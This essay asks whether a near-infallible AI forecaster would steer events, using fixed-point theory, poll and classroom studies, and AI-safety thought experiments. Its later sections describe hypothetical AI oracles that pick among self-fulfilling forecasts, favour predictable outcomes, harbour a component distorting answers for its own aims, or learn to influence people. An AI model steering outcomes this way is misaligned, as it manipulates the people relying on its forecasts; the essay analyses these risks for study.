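# Would a Near-Infallible AI Forecaster Steer Events, Given That Human Forecasts Barely Do?

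## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A forecast is a claim about how likely a future event is. A forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but a forecast about people can make the predicted event more or less likely, because they may hear it and act on it. Economists have written about this feedback since the 1920s, and machine-learning researchers study it under the name "performative prediction".

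This feedback is central to a dispute about whether an AI forecaster would steer events, meaning that it would bring about one outcome rather than another through its choice of what to forecast. Most measured effects of human forecasts are small, and sceptics infer that an AI forecaster would also have little influence. Others answer that an AI system with unprecedented accuracy, a very large audience and the public's deference would have a kind of influence that no pollster has had. AI safety researchers have worked on a simplified version of the problem. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, starts from an "oracle AI" that can influence the world through the probabilities it reports.

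### Private and public forecasts

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) introduced the distinction between private and public predictions in *The Predictability of Social Events*. A public forecast reaches people whose actions can affect the outcome, and a private forecast does not. A traffic engineer who writes in a notebook that the coast road will be clear on Saturday has made a private forecast. If a navigation app shows the same estimate to every driver in the region, the forecast is public and may well fail because drivers switch to the coast road and fill it.

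*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), uses traffic as an example of a self-negating forecast, one that moves the outcome away from the forecast figure. Its example of a self-fulfilling forecast is a video platform. When the platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

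The direction of the effect depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits. Bank depositors who hear a rumour about their bank are trackers, because each wants to withdraw if the others are about to.

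A forecast about one person can change what happens to that person because of how other people react to it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe two hospital models whose scores go to the staff. If one model estimates a high risk that a discharged patient will return, staff may provide follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. If the other estimates a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

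### Morgenstern's claim and the reply of 1954

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts defeat themselves. According to Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), a history of early American forecasters, he worked on the argument during a stay at Harvard, where a well-known forecasting service was publishing curves meant to chart the business cycle. Morgenstern thought the economy too complex for such curves. He also objected in principle, writing that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes's pursuit of Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess the other's move while knowing that the other is doing the same, so neither can settle on a final guess. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in an economy,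 which has far more than two such players.

This is too strong as a general claim, even before any mathematics. It fits the coast road but not the bank, where a widely believed forecast of failure can cause the failure.

Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, gave the formal reply in 1954. Simon was thinking of voters who move towards the party that leads in the polls (the bandwagon effect) and voters who move towards the party that trails (the underdog effect). Researchers still disagree about how strong these effects are, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, but the 1954 argument does not depend on the strength of either.

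A response function gives the outcome's probability, *R*(*q*), for each forecast *q* that might be published. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that *R*(*q*) = *q*. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one exists whenever the response function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome's probability jump.

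For a single probability, the proof can be drawn in a square. The horizontal side shows the published forecast, from 0% to 100%, and the vertical side shows the probability that results. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. At a forecast of 0%, the resulting probability cannot be less than 0%, so the curve of the response function starts on or above the diagonal. At a forecast of 100%, the resulting probability cannot exceed 100%, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the published forecast matches the probability that results. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

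A worked case shows how the theorem answers Morgenstern. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models complacent voters, who stay at home when a forecast makes their candidate look safe. In his formula the more extreme the forecast, the closer the true probability moves to 50%:

*R*(*q*) = 0.5 × *s* + *p* × (1 − *s*), where *s* = 4(*q* − 0.5)²

Here *p* is the probability that the candidate would win if nobody published a forecast. Suppose *p* is 90%. A forecaster who publishes 90% will be wrong, because the probability then falls to 64%. Publishing 64% is also wrong, because fewer supporters stay at home and the probability is 87%. If the forecaster works through these reactions in advance, much as Holmes and Moriarty do, the figures run 90, 64, 87, 68, 85 and so on. But the swings get smaller, and the figures converge on about 78%, where the published forecast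 matches the probability it produces.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that a self-consistent forecast exists when certain conditions hold, and those conditions can fail. Suppose a central bank rescues a certain bank whenever the published probability of its collapse reaches 50%. The probability of collapse is 80% without the rescue and 10% with it. No forecast is then self-consistent, because any figure below 50% is too low and any figure of 50% or more is too high. The response function jumps from 80% to 10% at the threshold, so it passes from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

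*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gets round such jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In the example, the forecaster could publish 49% with probability four-sevenths and 50% with probability three-sevenths. Across many similar banks, half would collapse, which matches forecasts of about 50%. This is little help to someone reading a single forecast, because the real risk after a published 49% is 80%, but it shows that continuity is unnecessary if forecasts only have to be correct on average.

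In practice, it is harder for the forecaster to know enough to find the self-consistent figure. Palacio-Vera points out that in the 1954 set-up the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and so may never find the figure even though it exists. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), which studies forecasts that feed into policy, reaches a compatible result. A forecaster who knows exactly how the policymaker will react can fully correct for the reaction and remain unbiased, but uncertainty about the reaction generally leads to a biased forecast. In Palacio-Vera's own model, the forecaster needs to know less. If the group contains a significant share of hermits, and people only partly revise their expectations after each error, the group settles at the correct figure after some oscillation, even when the forecaster did not know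 how many would believe the announcement.

Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This is true even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. The 1954 reply refuted Morgenstern's claim of a general impossibility, but a forecaster still has to discover how people will react, and in some settings no correct public prediction exists.

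### The response slope

The response slope measures how strongly a forecast affects its own outcome. It is the number of points the outcome's probability moves when the published forecast moves by one point, shown in the drawing as the steepness of the curve. A slope of 0 means that publishing the forecast has no effect. A positive slope means that the probability moves in the same direction as the forecast, and a negative slope means that it moves in the opposite direction.

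The slope also limits how many self-consistent forecasts there can be. The diagonal rises one point for each point to the right. If the curve always rises by less than that, it drops below the diagonal after touching it and stays below, so there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. To meet the diagonal again after dropping below it, the curve must have a slope above 1 somewhere. Such a slope makes several self-consistent forecasts possible but doesn't guarantee them, because the steep part of the curve may lie far from the diagonal. Palacio-Vera finds an edge case in groups made up entirely of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, where the slope is exactly 1, the curve runs along the diagonal, and every forecast on that stretch comes true.

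In Chan's simplest model, publishing a forecast *q* changes the event's probability from *p* to a weighted average of the two, *R*(*q*) = *αq* + (1 − *α*)*p*. The slope is the constant *α*. For any *α* below 1, the only self-consistent forecast is *p*, the probability the event had before anyone published a forecast.

A small slope also makes errors easy to repair. When a situation repeats, the forecaster can observe the reaction to the last forecast and publish the resulting figure as the next one. Each revision multiplies the distance from the self-consistent forecast by the slope. With a slope of 0.06, an error of 20 points falls to 1.2 points after one revision; with a slope of 0.8, it falls only to 16. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the machine-learning counterpart, in which a company repeatedly retrains a model on data that the model has influenced. Retraining converges on a single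 stable model if changes to the model affect the data weakly enough. How weak the effect must be depends on the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors.

### Why a small slope today can mean different things

A measured slope is one number, but several things go into it. A simple formula separates them. It is a teaching device with invented figures and does not come from any study:

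response slope = reach × weight × outcome sensitivity

Reach is the share of relevant decisions made by people or systems that receive the forecast. Weight is how far those who receive it move their belief towards it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Outcome sensitivity is how far the outcome's probability moves when everyone's belief about it moves by one percentage point. It is negative when expecting an outcome makes it less likely, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be congested.

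In case A, reach is 0.3, weight is 0.25 and outcome sensitivity is 0.8. Suppose the published forecast rises by one percentage point. The people behind 30% of the decisions see the new figure, and each raises their own estimate by a quarter of a point. Averaged over all decisions, belief rises by 0.075 points. Multiplying by the outcome sensitivity of 0.8 gives a rise of 0.06 points in the outcome's probability. Case B has a smaller audience and slightly less trust, but its outcome is much more sensitive to belief.

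| | Reach | Weight | Outcome sensitivity | Slope today | Slope at full reach and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Case B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.06 | 3 |

In both cases, a forecast ten points higher moves the outcome by 0.6 points, so researchers who measured only the slope could not tell the cases apart. A change that small would easily be lost in the noise of an election or a market. If everyone received the forecast and believed it fully, the slope would rise to 0.8 in case A and to 3 in case B.

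If the slope in case A stays below 1 across the whole scale, there is still only one self-consistent forecast, but publishing it amplifies other influences. News that would by itself raise the probability by 2 points also raises the forecast, which raises the probability again. At a slope of 0.8, the total rise is 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points, compared with 2.1 points at today's slope of 0.06.

Case B can have more than one self-consistent forecast. A slope of 3 cannot hold across the whole scale because probabilities stop at 100%, so the curve has to flatten somewhere. For example, a bank's probability of collapse might be 10% for any forecast up to about 37%, then rise three points for each point the forecast rises, and level off at 90% once the forecast passes about 63%. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are then all self-consistent. A trusted forecaster could publish either 10% or 90% and be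 right, so accuracy alone does not determine which of these it would choose.

A weak effect today could therefore stay weak or become much stronger. Sceptics can infer from small measured effects that future effects will also be small if reach and weight will not grow much, or if outcomes respond only mildly to belief. The proponents' case requires reach and weight to grow. For outcomes like the bank's, it also requires the outcome to be highly sensitive to belief, and a better forecaster does not automatically increase that sensitivity.

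The formula also has limits. A slope estimated from forecasts in one range may be wrong in another. With Chan's complacent voters and a candidate at 90%, the slope is 0 at a forecast of 50% and about −1.3 at a forecast of 90%, so a study of close races would miss the large effect in safe seats. The three factors may also depend on one another. Depositors who know that everybody has seen the same alarming figure may react more sharply than depositors who each heard it alone, so greater reach may also raise outcome sensitivity. Drivers who know that everybody has seen the same traffic forecast may instead discount it, because they expect the others to change roads.

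### What "near-infallible" means

A forecaster who is almost never wrong needs more than calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and so on for every number, but it can meet that standard while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Perdomo proves that when forecasts influence their outcomes, a forecaster can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in what happens. For the bank in case B, for example, a forecast of 50% is self-consistent but leaves the outcome as uncertain to depositors as a coin toss. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would be just as well calibrated and would have an average squared error of 0.09 instead of 0.25.

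Besides being calibrated, a near-infallible forecaster gives probabilities close to 0% or 100% on the questions that matter. Whether human affairs are regular enough to allow such forecasts is a separate question. If a forecast is public, its probabilities also have to be calibrated to what happens after people react to it. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an analysis of AI forecasters, defines a fixed point as a prediction that equals the model's beliefs about the world after making that prediction.

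When forecasts are self-negating, a forecaster can therefore be near-infallible in private but not in public. Suppose Chan's candidate would be certain to win if nobody published a forecast, and the forecaster knows it. Announcing 100% would keep so many supporters at home that it would cut the candidate's chance of winning to 50%. The only forecast that would remain accurate once published is about 81%, and knowing more about the race would not bring it closer to certainty.

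## The sceptics' case: measured effects of human forecasts are small

For about a century, people have published forecasts about other people's behaviour, and social scientists have spent much of that time measuring the effects. Sceptics can build their case on those measurements. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. Large audiences have long had access to forecasts about elections, the economy and individual people.
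2. Researchers who measured how these forecasts changed outcomes mostly found small effects, some of which faded.
3. An AI forecaster would mainly add accuracy, and a lack of accuracy is not what keeps the effects small.
4. An AI forecaster would therefore also have little influence over events.

This case is reconstructed from several literatures, and the researchers who support parts of it were writing about voters and schoolchildren, not AI. In *Teacher Expectations*, the psychologist Lee Jussim (2007) concluded from 40 years of research that teachers' expectations lead to "typically small but occasionally large self-fulfilling prophecies". In *The problem of feedback loops*, Arnesen (2018) drew on a study of attitudes towards Syrian refugees and compulsory measles vaccination, and thought that the fear of majorities growing with every published opinion poll may be unwarranted. The claim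 that better accuracy would change little is inferred from results like these and needs separate evidence.

### Win probabilities and turnout

Coverage of American elections has shifted from individual polls towards models that combine many polls to estimate each candidate's chance of winning. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how people react to these estimates. A modest lead in votes can look much larger when it is expressed as a probability. In their hypothetical Senate race, an expected vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

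Their first experiment used 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Each person read about a candidate who shared their views and an opponent who did not, then saw the candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. People who saw an 87% chance of winning expected their candidate to receive 64.6% of the vote, while people who saw the equivalent vote share, 55%, expected 56.5%. Averaged over all the forecasts, people who saw a chance of winning were also 7% more certain about who would win.

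Even so, they did not fully believe the number. Asked how likely their candidate was to win, people who had seen 87% answered 69.9% on average. If they would have said 50% without a forecast, they gave it a weight of about 0.54, moving a little over half of the way from 50% to 87%. This figure is rough because the researchers did not measure that starting point and many people confused the candidate's chance of winning with their vote share. In the whole sample, 38% gave the same answer for both.

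About 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. People can say this in a survey without having to act on it, so Westwood and colleagues designed a second experiment in which voting cost money. They recruited 1,171 people to play five rounds of an election game. Players started with $15 and joined one of two teams at random. After seeing a forecast, they chose whether to pay $1 to vote, which they believed would help their team. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

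Players voted less as the forecast moved away from 50%. A forecast 20 points from even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect. In a follow-up with 238 people, varying the stated group size between about 32 and about 512 players also made no detectable difference. Players seemed to rely on a general sense of whether their vote might count, rather than calculating the odds that it would decide the result.

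Westwood and colleagues argue that, if the game is a fair guide to real elections, forecasts could have changed turnout enough to matter in close states in 2016. Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning the presidency that year, and she lost Michigan by 0.2% and Pennsylvania by 0.7%.

Lower turnout changes the winner only if it hurts one side more than the other. In the game, players reacted in much the same way whether their team was ahead or behind. If both teams saw the same forecast, fewer people would vote but neither team would clearly benefit. The argument about 2016 therefore depends on Democrats having seen more of the forecasts than Republicans did. Websites that published win probabilities had left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats in a national election survey expected Clinton to win comfortably.

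A rough calculation with some invented figures shows how much depends on this imbalance. Suppose a candidate would get 52.3% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, which is about a 70% chance of winning on the survey experiment's scale. Suppose also that turnout would be 60% on both sides, and that a published forecast of 70% lowers it by 3.4 points among people who see it.

If all of the candidate's supporters see the forecast and none of her opponent's do, her vote share falls to about 50.8% and her chance of winning to about 58%. Raising the forecast from 50%, which has no effect on turnout, to 70% therefore lowers her chance by 12 points, an average response slope of about −0.6. If the share who see the forecast is 10 percentage points higher among her supporters than among her opponent's, her chance falls by about one point and the slope is about −0.06. A sceptic can therefore accept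 the experimental result and still expect a small slope in elections where both sides see similar forecasts.

### Field experiments on close elections

In real elections, voting takes time and effort, and people get information from many sources. In field experiments reported in *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) gave people poll results before an election and varied whether the polls indicated a close race. People changed their beliefs, although they overestimated the probability of a very close result. Their beliefs about closeness had no effect on whether they voted. A much larger follow-up during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between the poll information and turnout.

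This result supports the sceptics more than a failure to persuade would have. If people had ignored the polls, a more trusted forecaster might have had more effect. But if they changed their beliefs and still behaved as before, the weak factor was outcome sensitivity, which more trust would not increase.

Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on how much they assume the information changed people's beliefs. The method of delivery may also explain some of the null results. In a review of experiments on telling people how close an election is, Westwood and colleagues report that postcards had no effect on turnout, but researchers could not verify that anyone had read them. Telephoning people with poll results did affect turnout among those reached.

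*Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from Gerber and colleagues. It points out that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a message about something else, so any difference in turnout could have come from the wording rather than from what people believed about the race. The effect of perceived closeness on turnout is probably small, but the evidence does not show that it is zero.

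### Do polls win votes for the leader?

Polls may also change which side people support. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) tested for a bandwagon effect on three policies: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and publicly funding elections. They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each policy in a referendum. After some unrelated questions, each person read that a certain percentage of Americans supported the policy and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the percentage at random, between 20% and 80%.

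Raising the stated support from 20% to 80% increased people's own support by about 8.1 points, a response slope of about 0.14 in points of support (8.1/60). For free trade, the effect was 13.5 points, a slope of 0.23. Party loyalty did not predict people's views on free trade, and more people started near the middle of the scale. The slopes for Afghanistan and election funding were 0.10 and 0.06, and neither effect was statistically significant.

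The effect also depended on how strong a person's existing opinion was. In the study's statistical model, someone exactly undecided moved by almost 19 points over the same range, a slope of 0.31. For someone already certain to vote for or against a policy, the estimated effect was close to zero.

Rothschild and Malhotra conclude that polls can "produce opinion cascades", in which a majority grows because people hear that it is a majority. Their estimates imply that these cascades are short. Suppose news raises support for a policy by 10 points, and pollsters publish every change that follows. At a slope of 0.14, support rises by about 11.6 points in total. Even if everyone were undecided, with a slope of 0.31, the total would be only about 14.5 points.

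Every participant in this experiment saw the number, so reach was already 1. This addresses a common objection to small effects, which is that many people never see a particular forecast in most real situations, so its influence might grow with its audience. Here, a larger audience could increase the slope only if people react differently when they know that others have seen the same figure. More trust could still increase it. If participants gave the poll a weight of 0.5, full belief would double the average slope to about 0.27, still far below 1.

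When the slope is low, deliberate influence also harms a forecaster's reputation. Krause and Gahn, in *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?*, report that the winning margin was under 2.5 percentage points in over a quarter of parliamentary elections held in EU countries since 2000. In principle, a small effect could have changed some of those results.

Suppose, though, that a party is heading for 48.75% in a two-party race and a forecaster wants to bring it level. If the policy experiment's unrounded slope of 0.135 applied to elections, the forecaster would have to announce about 58% for the party to receive 50%. Everyone would see on election night that the forecast was eight points too high, and a forecaster who did this repeatedly would lose the trust on which the effect depends.

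Other experiments confirm that bandwagon effects exist, though they do not all measure them in the same way. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between politically active organisations. When they saw polls, votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average, and the effect appeared under different electoral systems and on different political issues. *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behavior* (Dahlgaard et al., 2017) found no evidence that the effect of polls varied between socio-demographic groups, and concluded that bandwagon behaviour comes from basic features of political thinking rather than from particular media or institutions.

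In *The Power of Polls?*, Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) ran ten experiments with simulated election campaigns in six countries. They note that the effect of polls on voting remains uncertain, even though polls have become more prominent. The effect is hard to measure partly because some researchers compare people who saw a poll with people who saw none, while others vary the numbers in the poll. Averaging the results of such experiments would not show how much voting changes for a given change in a poll's numbers.

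Evidence from real elections in France is harder for sceptics to dismiss. Many of these elections have two rounds, with the leading candidates from the first competing again a week later. In a working paper described by UCLA Anderson Review, a research magazine, Vincent Pons and Clémence Tricaud compared candidates who were almost tied in the first round. Those who narrowly came first were 5.8 percentage points more likely to win the election than those who narrowly came second. Pons and Tricaud attribute this to voters who want to be on the winning side.

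A first-round result gives voters information similar to a forecast, and nobody disputes who came first. The effect depends on rank, not on the size of the lead, so the response function jumps where one candidate overtakes another. In a near tie, naming a leader may therefore have a larger effect than the small change in the numbers suggests. Sceptics can reply that 5.8 points is still a modest effect for such trusted and widely reported information.

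### Teachers' expectations

A teacher's expectation is a forecast about one pupil. It counts as public under the definition in the previous section even if the pupil never hears it, because the teacher can act on it. In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified certain pupils who were about to make unusual progress. They had actually chosen the pupils at random. They reported that these pupils later gained more on intelligence tests than their classmates, apparently because their teachers expected more of them.

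Later results were much weaker. When Rosenthal repeated the experiment at a school in another part of the country, the pupils he had randomly labelled as promising did no better than the others, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021). Only slightly more than a third of the replications by various researchers found an effect.

*Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005) reviews 35 years of this research and concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms, but that their effects are typically small, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2. In other reviews, Rosenthal and Rubin (1978) estimated an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations and Raudenbush (1984) estimated 0.11, so the sceptical reading depends partly on which review one trusts.

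Jussim and Harber also found that the effects do not build up much over time or when several people hold the same expectation, and may be more likely to fade than to build up. The chapter *Accuracy and the Quest for the Powerful Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* describes them as "generally weak, fragile, and fleeting". This work is the best support for the claim that the effects of forecasts are short-lived. Researchers know less about how long the effects of polls last. Rothschild and Malhotra, for example, measured support immediately after people read the poll.

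The main exception in Jussim and Harber's review is that powerful self-fulfilling prophecies may occur among pupils from stigmatised social groups. If so, an average over all pupils could hide a strong effect on a minority. In the experiment on policy opinions, undecided people also shifted their views much more than the average.

A high success rate doesn't show that a forecaster influences events. An AI system could correctly predict every election without affecting any of them. Teachers' expectations predict how well pupils do, but Jussim and Harber conclude that this may be more because the expectations are accurate than because they change the pupils. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly point out that a machine-learning model can predict well by learning how people already behave or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

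### Economic forecasts

The academic debate began with economic forecasts, but their response slope is especially hard to measure. Researchers can show an inflation forecast to randomly chosen households and then ask what inflation they expect, which measures how much weight they give the forecast. A later survey can measure whether the change in expectations lasts.

Neither survey measures how much the forecast changes inflation. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how the new beliefs affect spending and wage demands, and how these affect prices across the economy. An experiment includes too few households to move the national inflation rate, so researchers have to use an economic model to estimate inflation's outcome sensitivity to the forecast.

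Financial markets react quickly enough to show some effects of forecasts directly. Westwood and colleagues describe an error on the night of the 2018 US House elections. At about 8:15 p.m., the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly showed a 60% chance that the Republicans would win the House, because its model had produced a biased estimate from partial vote counts. The odds of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (0.02 to 0.04 percentage points).

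Financial experts thought that traders expected higher inflation under a Republican House, and that random movement was an unlikely explanation because little else was happening at that hour. People with money at stake had apparently given a single mistaken forecast considerable weight and changed their beliefs. The outcome sensitivity was close to zero, because voting had already ended in much of the country and the forecast had little opportunity to change the election.

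### The implied response slopes

Only one of the main studies gives a response slope directly, because it varied a published number and measured the corresponding outcome in the same units.

| Study | What people received | Change in the forecast or belief | Change in the outcome | Implied response slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothschild and Malhotra | Poll on a policy | Stated support up from 20% to 80% | Intended support up 8.1 points | 0.14, in points of support |
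| Westwood and colleagues, voting game | Chance of winning | 20 points away from 50% | Voting down 3.4 points | Unknown; about 0 if both sides react alike |
| Gerber and colleagues | Polls before an election | Belief that the race was close; size of change uncertain | No effect on turnout found | Unknown, because turnout is not the election result |
| Farjam | Polls or no polls | No numerical change to compare | Votes for the leading option up 7% | Cannot be computed |
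| Pons and Tricaud | First-round result | First place instead of second in a near tie | Chance of winning up 5.8 points | Undefined, because the response jumps |
| Jussim and Harber | Teachers' expectations | Varies between studies | Correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2 | Cannot be computed in percentage points |
| Household experiments | Inflation forecast | Expected inflation | National inflation not measured | Needs an economic model |

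The figure of 0.14 comes from 234 people who answered questions about three policies, and the slope for free trade was almost four times the slope for election funding. The 0.14 figure therefore should not be used to represent all the others. The table supports the more limited claim that researchers who looked for large average effects in elections and classrooms have mostly not found them.

### Where the evidence runs out

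Several of these experiments measured beliefs or intentions. Rothschild and Malhotra asked about a hypothetical referendum, and the election game involved a payment of $1. Such measures could exaggerate the effect of forecasts, because people in a survey give their full attention to a number they might ignore during a campaign. They could also understate the effect, because participants saw the poll only once, while voters in a campaign may see similar figures every day for months.

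People also had good reason to doubt the forecasts. Real polls disagree with each other, and trailing candidates often dispute them. None of the participants had seen a forecaster be right about almost everything for years. Westwood and colleagues state that their findings concern how people interpret forecasts, not how accurate the forecasts are. Players in their game responded to the forecasts even though these were random numbers. But they had only five rounds to notice that the forecasts were worthless, which weakens the case for a sceptic who concludes from this that accuracy matters little.

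Evidence is mixed on whether people pay attention to a forecast's precision. In the Senate experiment, adding a margin of error to the vote share had no effect on people's certainty. But in a survey experiment in Germany, Krause and Gahn found that showing margins of error in a close race led more people to say they would vote for one of the two largest parties, especially when an accompanying comment stressed that the result was open. People may respond to precision when someone explains what it means. Evidence from French exit polls and weather forecasts tests more directly whether people respond more to better forecasts.

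The studies also provide little evidence about outcomes that depend much more on expectations, such as bank runs. Participants answered or voted individually, and most had little reason to fear what others would do after seeing the same figure.

Finally, most of the experiments measured the average response of ordinary voters, so they could not detect a forecast's effect on the decision of one powerful person. Westwood and colleagues give two examples of such effects from 2016. The Obama administration's confidence that Clinton would win was reportedly one reason for its muted response to Russian interference in the election. Shortly before the vote, FBI director James Comey told Congress that he was reopening the investigation into Clinton's emails. He later said he had felt a duty to tell Congress because he was certain she would win.

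## The proponents' case: a trusted AI forecaster would differ in kind

Most people who expect an AI forecaster to have great influence work on AI safety, and they reason more from thought experiments than from measurements. They can accept that pollsters have little effect and still argue that an AI forecaster could be so widely trusted that its effect would be different in kind.

The difference in kind begins when the response slope exceeds 1. There may then be several self-consistent forecasts, and the forecaster's choice between them can decide what happens.

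### The parable of the Predict-O-Matic

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski described the worry in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. The Predict-O-Matic is a machine built to predict as accurately as possible. People act on its answers, which begin to shape events. The story includes the lines "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise" and "Many people will vote based on its predictions."

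*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a collection of cases inspired by the story, identifies four separate problems in the story, including the self-fulfilling forecast, as with the stocks.

The machine might also favour outcomes that are easy to predict. The story recalls George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face for ever, and calls it "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The machine could favour such an outcome without malice. If either of two forecasts would come true once made, a machine scored on accuracy does better by choosing the one that leads to a world with fewer surprises.

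Betting on forecasts creates the opposite incentive. In a prediction market, someone who can change an outcome can bet on something unlikely and then make it happen, so the bettor, not the forecaster, steers events. The story's examples include assassinating someone and flooding the streets with jelly beans.

The last problem is that part of the machine might develop aims of its own. Training preserves whatever produces useful predictions, so it could preserve a component that usually predicts well but distorts a few answers for some other purpose.

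The claim that a trusted AI forecaster would differ in kind depends on self-fulfilling forecasts. A preference for predictable outcomes, or a component with its own aims, would affect how the forecaster used its influence. Neither would matter much if outcomes responded to forecasts as weakly as they did in the sceptics' experiments.

### Oracles whose answers come true

The idea that a forecaster could decide who wins an election is older than AI. *Real-Life Examples* quotes Simon's 1954 paper on elections, which found that at least one forecast will come true without changing the winner. But other forecasts may also come true, and if a pollster publishes one of those, the candidate who would otherwise have won loses.

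This requires votes to respond steeply to forecasts. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote after a forecast of a tie. For a forecast of 40% to come true, her vote has to fall by 12 points while the forecast falls by 10, an average slope of 1.2. In any such reversal, the slope between a tie and the published forecast must average more than 1. Rothschild and Malhotra measured a slope of about 0.14 for opinions on policies.

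AI safety researchers call an AI system that only answers questions an "oracle". *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a highly trusted oracle that is asked about the stock market. Whether it predicts a rise or a fall, people trade on the prediction and make it come true. Either answer would be correct, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the oracle gives. Its builders could tell it to choose whichever is better for humanity, but they would then have to specify what is better, which they had hoped to avoid by building a machine that only answers questions.

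*Predicting perverse donors* shows how far such feedback can move an outcome. A donor has written a cheque for £1 million and is willing to give up to £2 million. He asks the recipient to predict the gift, then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than the prediction. Whatever amount he first had in mind, the only accurate prediction is zero, or £2 million if he adds £1 instead of subtracting it.

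The example works only if the donor raises his gift by exactly £1 for each extra pound predicted. If he raised it by only 90p, subtracting £1 would move the accurate prediction from £1 million to £999,990. *Predicting perverse donors* concedes that donors are not normally so sensitive to predictions. It adds that real self-fulfilling predictions, notably in politics, tend to occur where the outcome was already close and needed only a small nudge.

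It predicts much larger effects when a forecast makes someone consider a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks a capable AI system to forecast next year's profit, and the AI forecasts zero. The owner assumes the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the AI instead forecasts $10 million, the owner looks for any project that could earn that much, finds a very risky gamble and puts all the company's money into it. If the gamble succeeds, that forecast also comes true.

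Much of the sceptics' evidence doesn't apply to this case, because it mostly concerns the average response of many people. Here one person makes the decision, receives the forecast and believes it. But the example assumes that the owner never asks what the disaster is. The forecast of $10 million also works only if the gamble is likely to pay off, so the AI would need to know a great deal about the company's projects.

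A reader of the piece objected that an AI trained to continue past sequences would never have seen such forecasts and so could not produce them. The reply was that it could learn gradually, because ordinary forecasts already change behaviour a little, and a system that learns which ones come true gets practice at influencing people.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the problem is an oracle's choice between several correct answers, not its influence, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answer. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if reported, although the 80% forecast is precarious. By choosing one, the oracle makes a decision about her company for reasons that her question did not supply. Heitzig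 therefore proposes that an oracle should report a range of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance.

His formula for the founder's case also shows how much trust the problem requires. The slope is about 0.49 at a forecast of 10%, 1.17 at 80% and 0.79 at 90%, and it peaks at about 1.33 in between. If the founder and her investors gave the forecast half as much weight, the slope would stay below 0.7, and there would be only one self-consistent forecast. Whether the oracle has more than one forecast to choose from can therefore depend on how much people trust it.

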